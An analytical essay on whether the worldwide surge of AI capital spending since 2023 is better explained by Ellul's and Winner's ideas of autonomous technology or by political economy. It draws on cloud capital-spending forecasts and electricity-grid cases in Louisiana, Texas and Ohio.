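# Autonomous technology or political economy: what drives the global buildup of AI capital

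## The AI buildup and two ways of explaining it

The AI buildup is the worldwide surge of investment in AI capital, under way since about 2023. AI capital consists of the specialised chips, data centres, power supply and trained models used to produce artificial intelligence services. Most of the physical part appears in company accounts as capital spending, which is money put into long-lived assets such as buildings and servers rather than running costs such as wages.

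The biggest buyers are cloud companies, which own vast numbers of computers and rent out access to them. TrendForce, a market research firm in Taiwan, forecast on 14 October 2026 that nine of these companies would spend $957 billion in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) lists the nine as Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle from the United States, and ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu from China.

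Growth on this scale has two broad explanations. One is that technology develops by a logic of its own, which nobody chose or fully controls. The other is that owners, profits, lenders and governments drive the growth. The explanations differ on the causes, and so also on whether anyone could stop, slow or redirect the buildup.

### What the money buys

The spending goes mostly to computers, and then to buildings to put them in. Charles Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), which tracks spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, quotes Google's breakdown for the third quarter of 2026. About 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and 35% went to data centres, which last seven to forty. Many of the new servers are rack-scale systems, cabinets of processors that work as a single computer. TrendForce's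 *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx of Top Nine* (2026) lists the main destinations for the spending as clusters of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculation), chips that the cloud companies design for themselves, and data centres that can power such dense equipment.

The $957 billion covers all capital spending by the nine companies, not just their investment in AI. By Fitzgerald's count, Amazon's capital spending in the third quarter was $78.7 billion, of which $51.1 billion went to its cloud division and the rest to its other businesses. The total also excludes spending by everyone else. 金融界's *TrendForce：预计2026年全球CSP资本支出总额逾9570亿美元 明年续增60%* (2026), a Chinese report of the same forecast, names Tesla, the data-centre operator CoreWeave and state-backed AI projects as further sources of demand. The research firm Dell'Oro expects worldwide data-centre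 spending to exceed $1 trillion in 2026, according to Converge Digest's *Dell’Oro: AI Infrastructure Spending Pushes 2026 Data Center Capex Above $1 Trillion*.

Estimates of the size of the AI boom can differ widely depending on what they count. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) warns against comparing venture capital, corporate capital spending and public research money as if they measured the same thing. It cites a Stanford figure of $33.9 billion for private investment in generative AI in 2024. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts capital spending by the largest cloud companies that year at $241 billion, about seven times as much.

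Spending does not track capacity either. When TrendForce raised its forecast of 2027 growth from 50% to 60%, it gave three reasons, none of which was an order for more machines: complete servers cost more, shortages have pushed up the price of parts, and some suppliers now want payment in advance. EconoTimes also reports that TrendForce expects revenue from AI servers to rise from about $479 billion in 2026 to nearly $920 billion in 2027, while shipments rise by almost 36%. That implies an average price per server about 40% higher. Newer servers also do more work than older ones, so the number of machines does not measure capacity either. If spending doubles, computing power could grow by much less than that, or by more.

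A large part of the growth in spending is clearly growth in prices, and memory chips are the extreme case. Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026) reports TrendForce's estimate that contract prices for server memory will rise about 270% in 2026, after rising 64% in the second half of 2025. It also puts memory at 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The 2027 share looks too high to take literally, because on the October forecast it would come to about $1 trillion, while TrendForce's own figures imply worldwide server revenue of about $1.1 trillion that year.

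### Five facts to explain

The size of the buildup needs explaining even after adjusting for prices, and it has repeatedly exceeded forecasts. In October 2025, TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) gave the first of several estimates of capital spending by cloud service providers (CSPs). Four months later, TrendForce raised its estimate in *Combined CapEx of Top Eight CSPs to Exceed $710 Billion in 2026* (2026). It raised the figure again to $830 billion in May and $957 billion in October. TrendForce added ByteDance to its list during this period, but that accounts for only a small part of the rise. Higher component prices account for another part. In May, TrendForce estimated that they made up roughly $25 billion of Microsoft's $190 billion budget. Spending on this scale matters to whole economies. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) finds that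 AI investment did much to sustain American demand in the first three quarters of 2025, though it was not the only source of growth.

The timing of the buildup is hard to account for with simple explanations of either kind. According to Vanguard, spending by the large cloud companies rose from $97 billion in 2020 to $159 billion in 2022, then fell slightly to $154 billion in 2023, the first full year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It then grew by 56% in 2024, 73% in 2025 and 87% in 2026, reaching $777 billion. (Vanguard's chart counts 2026 as actual spending, although the year is not over.) Vanguard forecasts nearly flat spending from 2027 to 2030, at between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion a year. Companies already wanted profit in 2015, and engineers already wanted better machines, so neither motive can by itself explain why spending took off in 2024.

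The buildup has spread across countries, but its ownership is much more concentrated. TrendForce's *AI Server Shipments Forecast Raised to Nearly 31% YoY in 2026* (2026) attributes nearly 90% of the nine companies' spending to the five American ones. TrendForce also expects the four Chinese companies to raise their spending by more than 80% in 2026, not far behind the group as a whole. It reports expansion abroad as well, with new Alibaba cloud regions in Brazil, France and the Netherlands, and large ByteDance investments in Thailand and Malaysia. Companies under two rival governments, with different laws and sources of money, are doing much the same thing at the same time. One would expect this if technology set the course, but also if the companies were watching and copying each other.

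The form of the buildup is easy to overlook because it now seems natural. AI could in principle have developed as many small programs, each for one job, on computers that people already own. Companies have instead chosen very large models in very large data centres. By Fitzgerald's account, Meta has a 20% share in data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion, on top of its own direct spending. An explanation of the buildup that would fit a world of small models equally well is incomplete.

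Last, the spending continues even though returns for many investors are still well below what they have spent. Fitzgerald reports that Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, meaning their operations brought in less cash than they needed to cover their capital spending. A company can have negative free cash flow and still be profitable, but many companies that develop AI models do run losses, and Meta says profit from Muse, its own costly AI system, is still to come. None of the three cut its 2026 spending plans in October, and Amazon and Google said they would spend considerably more in 2027. Microsoft trimmed its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

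### Autonomous technology, determinism and political economy

Autonomous technology is the idea that technology develops by its own logic and escapes the control of those who make and use it. Someone who holds this view might explain the buildup by saying that each generation of chips and models made a larger one the obvious next step, and that no company or government could refuse to take that step.

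Technological determinism is closely related to the idea of autonomous technology. It claims that technology follows its own path and that it shapes society, and a person can accept either claim without the other. Only the first claim concerns what caused the buildup, since the second is about effects, such as those on jobs or politics. *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), edited by the historians Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx, is among the works that also distinguish hard determinism from soft. On the hard view, once fast parallel chips and huge stores of digital text existed, giant models and the buildings to hold them were bound to follow, whoever was in charge. On the soft view, the technology made a large buildup likely, but people still influenced its size, its location and whom it served through laws, prices and ownership.

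Few scholars call themselves determinists, a word used mostly by critics. Outside universities the attitude is common, as the historian G. Pascal Zachary argues in Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026). He writes that nearly every influential American who speaks about AI presents it as in some basic way out of control, while academic specialists hold that society shapes technology. His main example is a video of October 2025 in which Senator Bernie Sanders said that everybody agrees AI will transform the country. Zachary finds this "wholly deterministic", which seems too strong. Sanders was talking about the effects of AI, and went on to say that there are strong disagreements about who will gain and who will be hurt. In the same video he proposed a 32-hour working week without loss of pay and higher taxes on the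 wealthy, which implies that he thinks people have a say in what happens.

Political economy explains events by who owns, who profits, who finances and who governs. On this account, data centres are being built because the owners of a few very rich companies expect them to bring profit and control of markets, because shareholders and lenders will pay for them, and because governments want them before their rivals have them. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026), a recent example of this approach, treats AI infrastructure as "a source of structural power", meaning that whoever holds it helps decide who gets to use advanced AI and who depends on whom.

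Each side can grant most of the other's facts. The same paper accepts that computing power, energy and data limit what AI developers can do, and a determinist can accept that Amazon wants to make money. Karl Marx belongs to both camps. His remark that the steam-mill gives you "society with the industrial capitalist" is a common example of determinism, although readers dispute whether he meant it that way. His analysis of capital is also a main source of political economy.

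The two accounts disagree about what would have happened if the same chips and training methods had belonged to public utilities with no shareholders and no foreign rivals. A hard determinist would expect much the same data centres, perhaps a few years later, while a political economist would expect them to be probably smaller and probably put to other uses. Nobody can run this experiment, so the five facts matter as evidence for testing the two accounts.

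### Two questions that people run together

Whether something could have turned out differently is a separate question from whether anyone can change it now. English spelling is full of historical accidents and could easily have turned out differently, yet reformers have tried for centuries to tidy it up and have mostly failed. Conversely, the slope of the ground determines where a river runs, but engineers can still dam it.

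So one can believe that the buildup began in free decisions and is now very hard to stop. At the end of September 2026, Google had $924 billion in future purchase commitments and another $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not yet begun, according to the company's statement in Fitzgerald. Its managers have less freedom now than they had in 2023. One can also believe that large models were bound to arrive once the parts existed, but that a government could still tax the data centres, license them or limit their number.

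The political theorist Langdon Winner complained about a version of this confusion some 25 years ago, in an essay that Zachary quotes. He thought that scholars who stress that society shapes technology had good methods for reconstructing past choices, but that these methods were "distinctly impotent" for "matters before us right now". Showing that the bicycle could have looked different, for example, does not tell anyone how to redirect a technology that is growing now.

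The two questions affect each other in one way, through what people believe. A government that thinks a technology is coming regardless has a reason to build it first, and by building it helps make the belief true. Zachary's example is a letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939 and the physicist Leo Szilard mostly wrote. In it, they warned that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. The letter helped start the Manhattan Project, in which American scientists and engineers worked to get the bomb before Germany did, though Germany never made a sustained effort to build one.

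## Ellul: technique as a system that extends itself

Jacques Ellul (1912–1994), a law professor in Bordeaux and a veteran of the French Resistance, made one of the fullest cases that technology is autonomous. In *The Technological Society* (1954), he argued that modern methods grow out of one another, and that the people who use them have less and less say in where they lead. The AI buildup is a useful test of his ideas because he died long before it and could not have chosen it to suit them.

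Ellul calls his subject technique, and machines are only a small part of it. A technique is any method for getting a result, and people have always had them. Chapter 1 gives the example of climbing a tree and picking the ripe fruit with as little effort as possible. He argues that people have since begun to compare methods deliberately, calculate which one works best and drop the rest. He calls this "the quest of the one best means in every field", and his examples include factory work, economic planning, police files, propaganda, medicine and swimming.

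By this definition, a data centre involves much more technique than hardware. The techniques include the procedure for training a model, the tests that rank models, the software that divides work among thousands of processors, and the contracts that give Meta a share in some of its data-centre projects. Explaining the buildup in Ellul's way means explaining how all these methods came to depend on one another.

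Ellul did not think the rise of technique was inevitable. *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique* (Heystee, 2023) lists the five conditions that he thought came together by coincidence around 1800: long technical experience, a growing population, a suitable economy, a society loose enough to change, and a clear intention to improve methods. He thought the resulting system had become very hard to change. One of the five conditions is economic, so political economy has at least some part in his account of the origin.

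### Choice and growth

In chapter 2, Ellul describes six characteristics of modern technique. The first is automatism, which means that once people have measured two methods, nobody really chooses between them. Ellul believes the better method wins whatever anyone thinks, just as four is greater than three. In his view, the person who seems to choose is only "a device for recording effects and results". Custom and personal skill lose out too, because people who rely on them cannot keep up with people who calculate.

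A buyer of servers does choose more or less like this. If one processor can train a model for half the money and half the electricity, the buyer's taste hardly matters. The larger choice, to build a few enormous models rather than many small programs, fits this description much less well. Nobody can rank those two options the way one ranks four and three, because the answer depends on whether one counts the best score on a hard test, the cost per user, the electricity used, or who ends up in control. Companies had to decide what to count before they could calculate which option was better.

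Efficiency is also an odd explanation for a technology that uses so much data and energy. In chapter 1, Ellul offers a partial answer by refusing to equate technique with productivity. He points to weapons such as the hydrogen bomb, which produce nothing but are still among the most powerful technical creations. On that reading, "efficient" means effective, and the energy used by the largest models is no objection if they get the best results. But in chapter 2 he credits Lenin's political method with getting the same result from fewer resources, and says that the Americans, whose political technique is inferior, must make up for it with "an enormous expenditure of resources". By that standard, a trillion dollars' worth of equipment could be a sign of crude technique. Almost any method that people adopt is efficient in one of these two senses, so efficiency explains very little.

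Self-augmentation, the second characteristic, is central to Ellul's case. Most inventions combine earlier ones, so the more methods there are, the more combinations become possible. Thousands of people make small improvements, and once enough of these have accumulated, almost anyone with the right training can take the next step. He cites simultaneous discovery as evidence, writing that by 1939 researchers in Germany, Norway, the Soviet Union, the United States and France had reached about the same point in atomic research. Solutions also create new problems for technicians. Kitchen waste-disposal units polluted rivers, so somebody had to work out how to put oxygen back into the water. Ellul states as laws that technical progress within a civilisation is irreversible and that it tends to grow geometrically.

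The history of AI chips fits Ellul's account well. Engineers designed graphics processors to draw video games, without planning for AI, and researchers later found that the same kind of arithmetic could train neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind today's AI. Cabinets packed with these processors then needed buildings with more power. AI that speeds up AI research would be an even purer example of technique extending itself.

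AI capital spending fits Ellul's account badly. It dipped in 2023 and then rose sharply, and Vanguard expects it to level off from 2027. A steady multiplication of technique doesn't explain these changes. Much of the recent growth also comes from higher prices, which are not technical progress.

Ellul says his laws are true of techniques as a whole, "and not of any particular technique", which may run into barriers or fall out of use. So they do not imply that data centres will keep growing. If the buildup stopped in 2028 and engineers turned to something else, both laws would still hold. This makes them hard to refute and of limited use for understanding AI in particular.

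### How the parts hang together

The third characteristic is monism, by which Ellul means that all techniques form one whole, so nobody can keep the good uses and throw away the bad. He argues that police who want to be sure of catching criminals must watch everybody, and that physicists who wanted nuclear power had to develop the bomb first. He quotes the French politician Jacques Soustelle, who said of the bomb, "Since it was possible, it was necessary."

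The history of nuclear power counts against Ellul's argument. A reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942, more than two years before the first bomb test, and Canada and Japan later built nuclear power stations without ever building bombs. Ellul also grants that research turned toward a bomb because states were at war and paid for one, which is a political cause.

Ellul's monism describes AI hardware better than AI services. The same servers can run a medical model, an advertising system or a surveillance system, so a town that approves a data centre cannot easily approve only the uses it likes. But the company that runs the servers can turn away a customer or block a use, even if the hardware could support it.

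The buildup best matches the fourth characteristic, the necessary linking of techniques. Ellul illustrates it with cotton. The flying shuttle of 1733 increased demand for yarn, so James Hargreaves invented the spinning jenny. That produced more yarn than weavers could use, so Edmund Cartwright built a mechanical loom. Factories then needed managers, banks and railways, and eventually a state able to coordinate them all. In his account, machines both produced and required capital.

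In AI, similarly, faster processors need more memory beside them, fuller cabinets need more power and cooling, and bigger buildings need lenders and long leases. Late deliveries made Microsoft trim its 2026 spending plan, a constraint much like the yarn shortage.

But people can respond to a shortage in more than one way. In Ellul's story, somebody invents a machine. In 2026, a shortage of memory chips sent prices soaring. New factories and designs may follow, but the immediate result is that a lot of money goes to the firms that already make memory. The technical link explains why the cloud companies need memory, but who profits from that need depends on who owns the factories.

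### Everywhere, and by its own rules

Universalism, the fifth characteristic, has two sides. First, technique spreads into every part of life. A single AI model that drafts contracts, writes software and keeps lonely people company is a very good example. Second, technique spreads from country to country. Armies and traders carried Western methods around the world, and Ellul thought all countries were at different points on the same path, with France about thirty years behind the United States and China perhaps eighty.

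Ellul expected China to change more slowly than it has, but so far he has been right about the direction. Chinese cloud companies are now building data centres much as the American ones do. The American companies still do most of the spending, but Ellul also expected concentration. He thought that the countries with superior technique would subordinate the others, and he dismissed political and economic explanations of this as "superficial and ridiculous" without arguing against them. A political economist would start with the fact that the American companies have more money to spend.

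Ellul's last and boldest claim is that technique is autonomous. Its "own internal necessities are determinative", he writes, so economics, politics and morality do not set its course. He makes an exception only for the laws of physics and biology, which engineers have to work with.

Some of the buildup looks like technique extending itself. Amazon, Google and Meta kept to their spending plans for 2026 although their free cash flow was negative. But investors who expect large profits and are willing to wait for them would behave the same way. Building that continued after money ran short would be better evidence of autonomy. The closest test so far is 2023, when spending dipped just after ChatGPT had shown the public what the technology could do.

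### The quarrel with political economy

"Capitalism did not create our world; the machine did", Ellul writes in chapter 1, and he considers it useless to rail against capitalism. His main reason is that the machine arrived in a nineteenth-century society that had no place for it. He attributes the slums, the noise and the dismal factories to this mismatch, and sees capitalism as one aspect of the disorder. In chapter 2 he adds the example of workers replaced by a machine. They must retrain or move whether a company or a socialist state owns the machine, and he finds both remedies inhumane.

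Ellul also argues that capitalism holds technique back, drawing on the economist Thorstein Veblen, who saw a conflict between business and the machine. Owners need time to earn back the price of one machine before they buy a better one, so they cannot replace equipment as fast as engineers improve it. Some buy patents for new machines and never use them. Ellul concluded that technique would eventually crush capitalism.

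The AI buildup does not fit well with Ellul's argument that capitalism slows technique. The cloud companies buy better servers before their old ones wear out, and shareholders and lenders are paying to install new machinery as fast as suppliers can deliver it. Either capitalism has changed or it never slowed technique much. Here private capital is speeding technique up, so an explanation of the speed has to include the people who provide the money.

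In *The Technological System*, published in French in 1977, Ellul (1980) no longer predicts that capitalism will collapse. He says in the introduction that it "has been swallowed up by the technological system". He was impressed by the Czech philosopher Radovan Richta, who held that new value came from scientific invention and technical innovation rather than from human work. If Richta was right, Marx's theory, which traces profit to value that workers create and owners keep, no longer applies. Ellul (2004) makes the point more plainly in chapter 2 of *Perspectives on Our Age*, a book that grew out of interviews for Canadian radio. He grants that capitalism still exists, but says that power and the capacity to reproduce value have left capital and "are now inherent in technique".

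This view has some merit, since producing a leading chip or model takes know-how as well as money. But know-how achieves little without capital, and as a technique becomes more expensive to use, its users must give up more power to whoever can pay for it. A small group that invents a better way to train large models, for example, must still rent thousands of processors on terms set by their owners.

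Ellul himself came close to the political economists' claim that the motives of owners and governments decide which techniques get funded. In chapter 2 of the 1954 book, he notes that technique is so expensive that it has to bring in money, prestige or force, depending on the regime, and that without such motives nobody would fund the research and "there would be no technique".

### A system without feedback

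The 1977 book treats technology as a system, a set of parts that react to one another and combine more readily with each other than with anything outside. Most systems also have feedback, a way of detecting a bad result and changing the process that caused it. In chapter 4, Ellul argues that the technological system has none. When a technique does harm, people add another technique to treat the harm and leave the source alone. Ellul complains that French builders kept putting up the cheapest kind of housing for twenty years, although it was plainly bad for its residents. The system works with information about itself, but the damage shows up elsewhere, in families or landscapes, and only people can report it back to where the process starts.

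One fact about the buildup seems to fit Ellul's claim that the technical system lacks feedback. Higher prices normally lead buyers to order less, but when equipment became more expensive in 2026, TrendForce raised its forecast of spending in 2027. Financial feedback does exist, since lenders can refuse to lend, share prices can fall, and companies report their cash flow every quarter. But these signals don't reflect what a data centre does to a town's water supply or to somebody's job unless a law or a protest makes the company pay for it. Economists call such costs externalities and usually propose taxing them, whereas Ellul lists them among the problems that have no technical solution. He is right that the information is missing, but a tax on data centres would be one way to supply it.

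Heystee uses Ellul to argue that technology was out of control before AI. He mainly responds to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who warned in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a machine far cleverer than people might pursue goals harmful to them. Heystee uses "out-of-control" to mean acting against human interests or purposes, with no obvious way to correct this. He argues that modern society already pursues efficiency instead of human ends, so what Bostrom fears for the future is "a present reality".

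The conclusion is stronger than the premise, because a society that does not aim at human ends may still serve many of them rather than work against them. The two dangers also differ in kind. Bostrom worries about a machine with a goal, while in Ellul's account the technological system "has no intention and no objective". People could face both problems at once, and the first would not make the second less serious.

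### Who acts, and what causes what

Ellul often writes as if technique were a person, as when he says it "tolerates no judgment from without". The obvious objection is that only people, not methods, can tolerate or refuse things. Heystee replies that the personification is only Ellul's style, since technique exists only in what people and machines do, and tries to rewrite Ellul's claims with people as the actors.

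The same rewriting can be applied to the buildup. "Technique selects the most efficient means" becomes "purchasing managers pick the fastest processor because their employers judge them by results". This makes the claim clearer, but it also introduces employers, who have reasons for judging by results. If managers who choose differently lose customers to rivals, then competition explains the choice, and Ellul mentions competition without developing it. In the 1964 foreword, he defends his approach by arguing that some social facts do not reduce to individual decisions. That is reasonable, since a traffic jam is real although no driver wants it. But one can explain a traffic jam by saying what each driver is trying to do, and Ellul seldom explains technique in that way.

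The other objection is that Ellul gives no causal mechanism. He addresses this in chapter 3 of the 1977 book, where he says that sociologists cannot isolate causes as chemists do. He looks instead for a "determining factor", something that recurs in a society's major problems and explains their contradictions. One of his examples is the modern state, which grows while citizens and politicians lose influence over it. He traces both changes to technology, arguing that complex techniques need state coordination and that only experts understand them.

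This method is seriously flawed because, if technique includes every efficient method in every field, it will turn up in every modern problem, whatever the cause. Ellul also compares a determining factor to a catalyst, which speeds up a reaction between substances that are already present. In the AI buildup, those substances could well be money and rivalry.

Ellul does offer mechanisms for this growth: inventions combine, one machine creates a shortage that another relieves, owners of expensive techniques are under pressure to use them at once, and technicians defend technology because it is their livelihood. These are plausible, and a political economist could accept the last two as they stand because they are about people's interests, but none of the four explains the timing of the AI buildup.

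### What Ellul thinks people can do

Ellul calls technique a form of determinism but rejects fatalism, because he thinks its pressures become inevitable only if people give in to them. In the 1964 foreword, he compares himself to a doctor who describes the probable course of a disease. A general war or an act of God could prove him wrong, and so could enough people seeing the threat and deciding to resist it. For Ellul, people exercise freedom by overcoming a necessity, and "the first act of freedom" is to become aware of that necessity.

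Ellul admits that he does not know what comes after awareness. The next step looks difficult because, as he argues in chapter 2, people who refuse technical means lose to people who use them. Everyone in a company might understand why its data centres keep growing and still see no safe way for it to be the first to stop expanding them.

Ellul's life offers more guidance than his theory. In chapter 1 of the interviews, he recalls that he left politics after 1947, convinced that politicians were powerless against the bureaucracy. He then spent fifteen years trying to turn the French Reformed Church into a force for social change, and failed. He had more success working with young delinquents, and he joined local groups that fought development on the coast of Aquitaine, his home region. His motto was "Think globally, act locally". An opponent of the AI buildup who followed it would expect little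 from presidents and would contest a particular data centre in a place she knows.

In Aquitaine, Ellul encountered technique, bureaucracy and capitalism together. He says officials and owners of capital "were using the argument of technique to force acceptance of ...", many of which were technical mistakes that led nowhere. These opponents had interests of their own and found it useful to claim that technique left no choice.

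## Winner: how societies adapt themselves to their technologies

Ellul found in Aquitaine that claims of technical necessity are sometimes true and sometimes a convenient excuse. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) tried to work out how far such necessities really rule a society. He had studied at Berkeley during the student protests of the 1960s, and in the preface he traces the book to a December 1964 speech in which Mario Savio urged fellow students to throw their bodies on the gears of an odious machine.

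Political scientists usually ask who governs, and compare the power of voters, officials, business owners or classes. Winner thinks this matters but also asks "What governs?", meaning whether a society that depends on large technical systems has to do certain things whoever is in office. For instance, any mayor, socialist or conservative, must keep the water running and so must find money for pumps.

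Winner borrows a lot from Ellul, though he compares *The Technological Society* to a hall of mirrors with no way out. He rejects Ellul's forecast that the state would end up coordinating everything, and expects the people who run large systems to be strong enough to resist a central authority. In the United States, where five companies do most of the AI spending, the buildup looks more like what Winner expected than what Ellul did.

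Winner's theory is also easier to test than Ellul's, because he describes processes that one can look for in a particular case. Electricity is a good case because Winner uses it as an example himself and because it has become one of the main limits on building data centres.

### How much power

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). One terawatt-hour would supply nearly 100,000 American homes for a year. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that studies energy markets, expects data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, according to Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026). This implies growth of about 16% a year.

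Much of the new demand would come from a few very large sites. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, counts 93 big AI projects with a planned capacity of about 50 gigawatts, roughly Britain's peak demand. If they ran at full power all year, they would use about 440 terawatt-hours, nearly as much as all the world's data centres used in 2025.

Grids cannot yet supply all the planned data centres. In some of the main growth markets, these would need more power than current total peak demand, according to 东方财富网's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), a Chinese report on the IEA's November outlook. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) lists Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland as places where plans far exceed grid capacity, and adds that power equipment is scarce and grid connections are slow. The IEA does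 not expect companies to build everything they have planned. But shortages have not stopped growth so far, and IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026) describes a surge despite tightening bottlenecks.

The figure for 2030 is a forecast of what people will use, not what they need. It assumes that governments carry out the policies they have already announced, and would be different under other policies.

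### Drift

Winner uses "drift" for change that nobody steers. People adopt many technologies, each for narrow reasons, and the technologies interact in ways that no person or institution planned. One of his examples comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Sami, reindeer herders in northern Finland. They took up snowmobiles to make herding faster, and each purchase was sensible. Some herders did well, while others lost their livelihood and had to look for paid work. A very equal community became unequal almost overnight, though nobody had decided that it should.

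Such results are usually called unintended consequences, but Winner remarks that they "are not not intended", meaning that planners seldom try to prevent them. People also adopt a new technology partly because they expect it to do more than its makers had in mind, so in a sense they have accepted its unforeseen effects in advance.

Drift causes trouble for democracies that rely on interest groups. People can organise to defend an interest only if they know it is under threat, and people harmed by a technology often find out after the change has taken hold. By then they can ask for compensation but not for a different decision. A family is in this position when its electricity bill rises because its utility has built new lines for data centres.

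A company that applies for a gigawatt of power knows what it is asking for, and anyone who reads the IEA's forecasts can see roughly what will follow. Winner himself says that people could have foreseen and limited many supposedly unforeseen effects, such as the noise of cities. So drift describes fairly well how the buildup reached many households and town councils, but it doesn't explain well why the companies are building.

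### The technological imperative

A technology often works only if people rebuild its surroundings to suit it. Winner calls this the technological imperative and insists that there is nothing mysterious about it, since one can list what a device needs in order to run. Some of these requirements are other devices and organisations, as cars need roads and repair shops. Others are resources that nobody had thought of as scarce. He notes, for example, that there was no shortage of hearts before surgeons learned to transplant them.

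Winner argues that if people want a result and have chosen a means to it, they must supply whatever the means needs, and then whatever those things need in turn. His example is electricity. Once people rely on electrical equipment for basic activities, they must build enough power stations to run it, and anyone who objects will seem foolish or malicious. Sometimes the adaptation comes before the technology, as when a government reorganises schools and laws to prepare for industries that have not arrived.

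A data centre certainly needs a great deal of electricity in one place, and no lobbyist made this up.

But the need for electricity doesn't determine which fuel is used to generate it. Kitson reports that the IEA expects carbon dioxide emissions from data centres to rise by 70% by 2030. If that is measured from 2025, emissions will grow more slowly than consumption, so the average unit of power will be somewhat cleaner. The equipment also doesn't determine who pays for a new power line, or whether a data centre must keep running at full power during a heatwave. In 2025 Texas made data centres adapt to the grid by passing Senate Bill 6, which lets the grid operator cut off large new users in an emergency.

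Louisiana went the other way. In August 2025 the state's Public Service Commission allowed the utility Entergy to build three gas-fired power stations, with a capacity of about 2.3 gigawatts, chiefly to supply a data centre that Meta was building in Richland Parish. Once Meta had decided to put so much computing in one rural district, somebody had to provide a lot of new power, but it did not have to come from gas. The financial terms left even more room for choice. Meta's contract lasts fifteen years, about half the normal life of a gas plant, which leaves Entergy's other customers at risk of paying for the rest. In 2024 the legislature had also offered large data centres relief from sales tax on their equipment, which may persuade a company to come but is not technically necessary to run a data centre.

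Winner often writes that "we" choose a technology and must then supply what it needs. In Louisiana, Meta chose the technology, and a public commission arranged the supply of what it needed. The requirement was real, but it came from Meta's plan, and the commission could have refused or asked for better terms.

### Reverse adaptation

In reverse adaptation, people change what they want to suit a tool they already have, rather than looking for a tool that will provide what they want, as is ordinarily assumed. Winner gives the example of American high-school students who spend much of their last year practising for machine-marked entrance tests. Because the machines could not mark essays, an official of the testing organisation warned that teachers would stop requiring students to write.

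Winner lists five ways large organisations do this on a bigger scale. They control the markets they sell in, influence the politicians who are supposed to regulate them, and look for a new job when their original one is finished, as NASA did after the moon landings. They also stimulate the needs they serve, and announce threats or shortages that only their own growth can solve. Winner was especially struck by the power companies of the 1970s, which spent millions advertising luxury appliances while warning the public of an energy crisis.

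Winner usually makes "the system" the subject of these sentences, meaning a large body of people and machines. As with Ellul's "technique", one can replace it with people, usually the managers. Political economy often describes managers who stimulate demand and court regulators, so this part of Winner's theory is much closer to the rival view than it looks.

Some demand for AI seems to fit the pattern. A person who searches Google may get an AI-written answer without asking for one, and the company can count that answer as use of its AI. Producing these answers uses computing power and electricity, but the count does not measure how much people wanted them.

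Winner also points out that the people who announce a shortage often have most of the information about it. Outsiders can see the shortage but are in no position to ask what caused it or whether there are alternatives. Ohio found a way around this problem. In 2023 the utility AEP Ohio had so many requests from data centres that it stopped accepting new ones in central Ohio. In July 2025 Ohio's Public Utilities Commission ordered new large data centres to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve for up to twelve years, even if they use less. Several big cloud companies and their trade association had argued for easier terms. According to AEP Ohio, requests then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13.

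More than half of the declared need disappeared once it had a price. Some developers probably took their projects to other states, and some may have applied in several places for a single project, so the fall does not measure how much demand was imaginary. But a utility that planned for all 30 gigawatts would have been building for many customers who were unwilling to commit. The remaining 13 gigawatts is still very large, which suggests the companies were not just inventing a crisis.

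### Momentum, and who keeps it up

In *Networks of Power* (1983), the historian Thomas Hughes traced the growth of electricity supply in the United States, Germany and Britain between 1880 and 1930. Large systems become harder to change as they grow because owners invest in equipment that lasts for decades, engineers build careers on the systems, manufacturers design products to fit their standards, and banks, suppliers and towns come to depend on them. Hughes called the result momentum. He thought that society influences a system more when it is young, and that the system influences society more as it ages, but he denied that even the largest systems become autonomous.

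One of Winner's examples is a dam at Muscle Shoals in Alabama. The American government began building it during the First World War to power the production of nitrates for explosives. The war ended before the dam was finished, so the government had to find another use for it. Politicians argued for years about what that should be, until the dam became part of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power and development agency, in 1933.

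The power stations in Louisiana could have a similar history. AI capital probably has more momentum in its power supply than in its chips. If Meta's servers last about six years, as Google's do, Meta could go through five sets during the life of one gas plant. Entergy earns a return on the plants it builds, and the parish will get used to the tax revenue, so if Meta left after fifteen years, both would have good reason to look for another customer that needs a great deal of power.

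But "momentum" is a risky metaphor. A moving body keeps moving unless something stops it, while a power system would soon fail if people stopped paying wages, renewing contracts and asking regulators for permission. The critic suspects that Winner and Hughes make this work look like a force of nature, and so hide the people who profit from it. The historian Leo Marx worried similarly about the word "technology". The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy* quotes his view that the word hides relations between people, and that "Technology, as such, makes nothing happen."

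Winner expected Marxists to raise this objection and to call his imperatives signs of a ruling class at work. He replies that it makes little difference who is in control, because people in power will have to take about the same steps for the "maintenance and growth" of technical systems, whatever their class or motives.

The reply works much better for maintenance than for growth. Any government of Louisiana, socialist or conservative, has to keep the power on in its hospitals, but it does not have to add 2.3 gigawatts for one new customer. Ohio's regulators kept the grid working while changing the terms of its expansion, and many of the customers then withdrew. That would be strange if the technology itself had required the growth, but it makes sense if companies had been reserving power because it cost them little.

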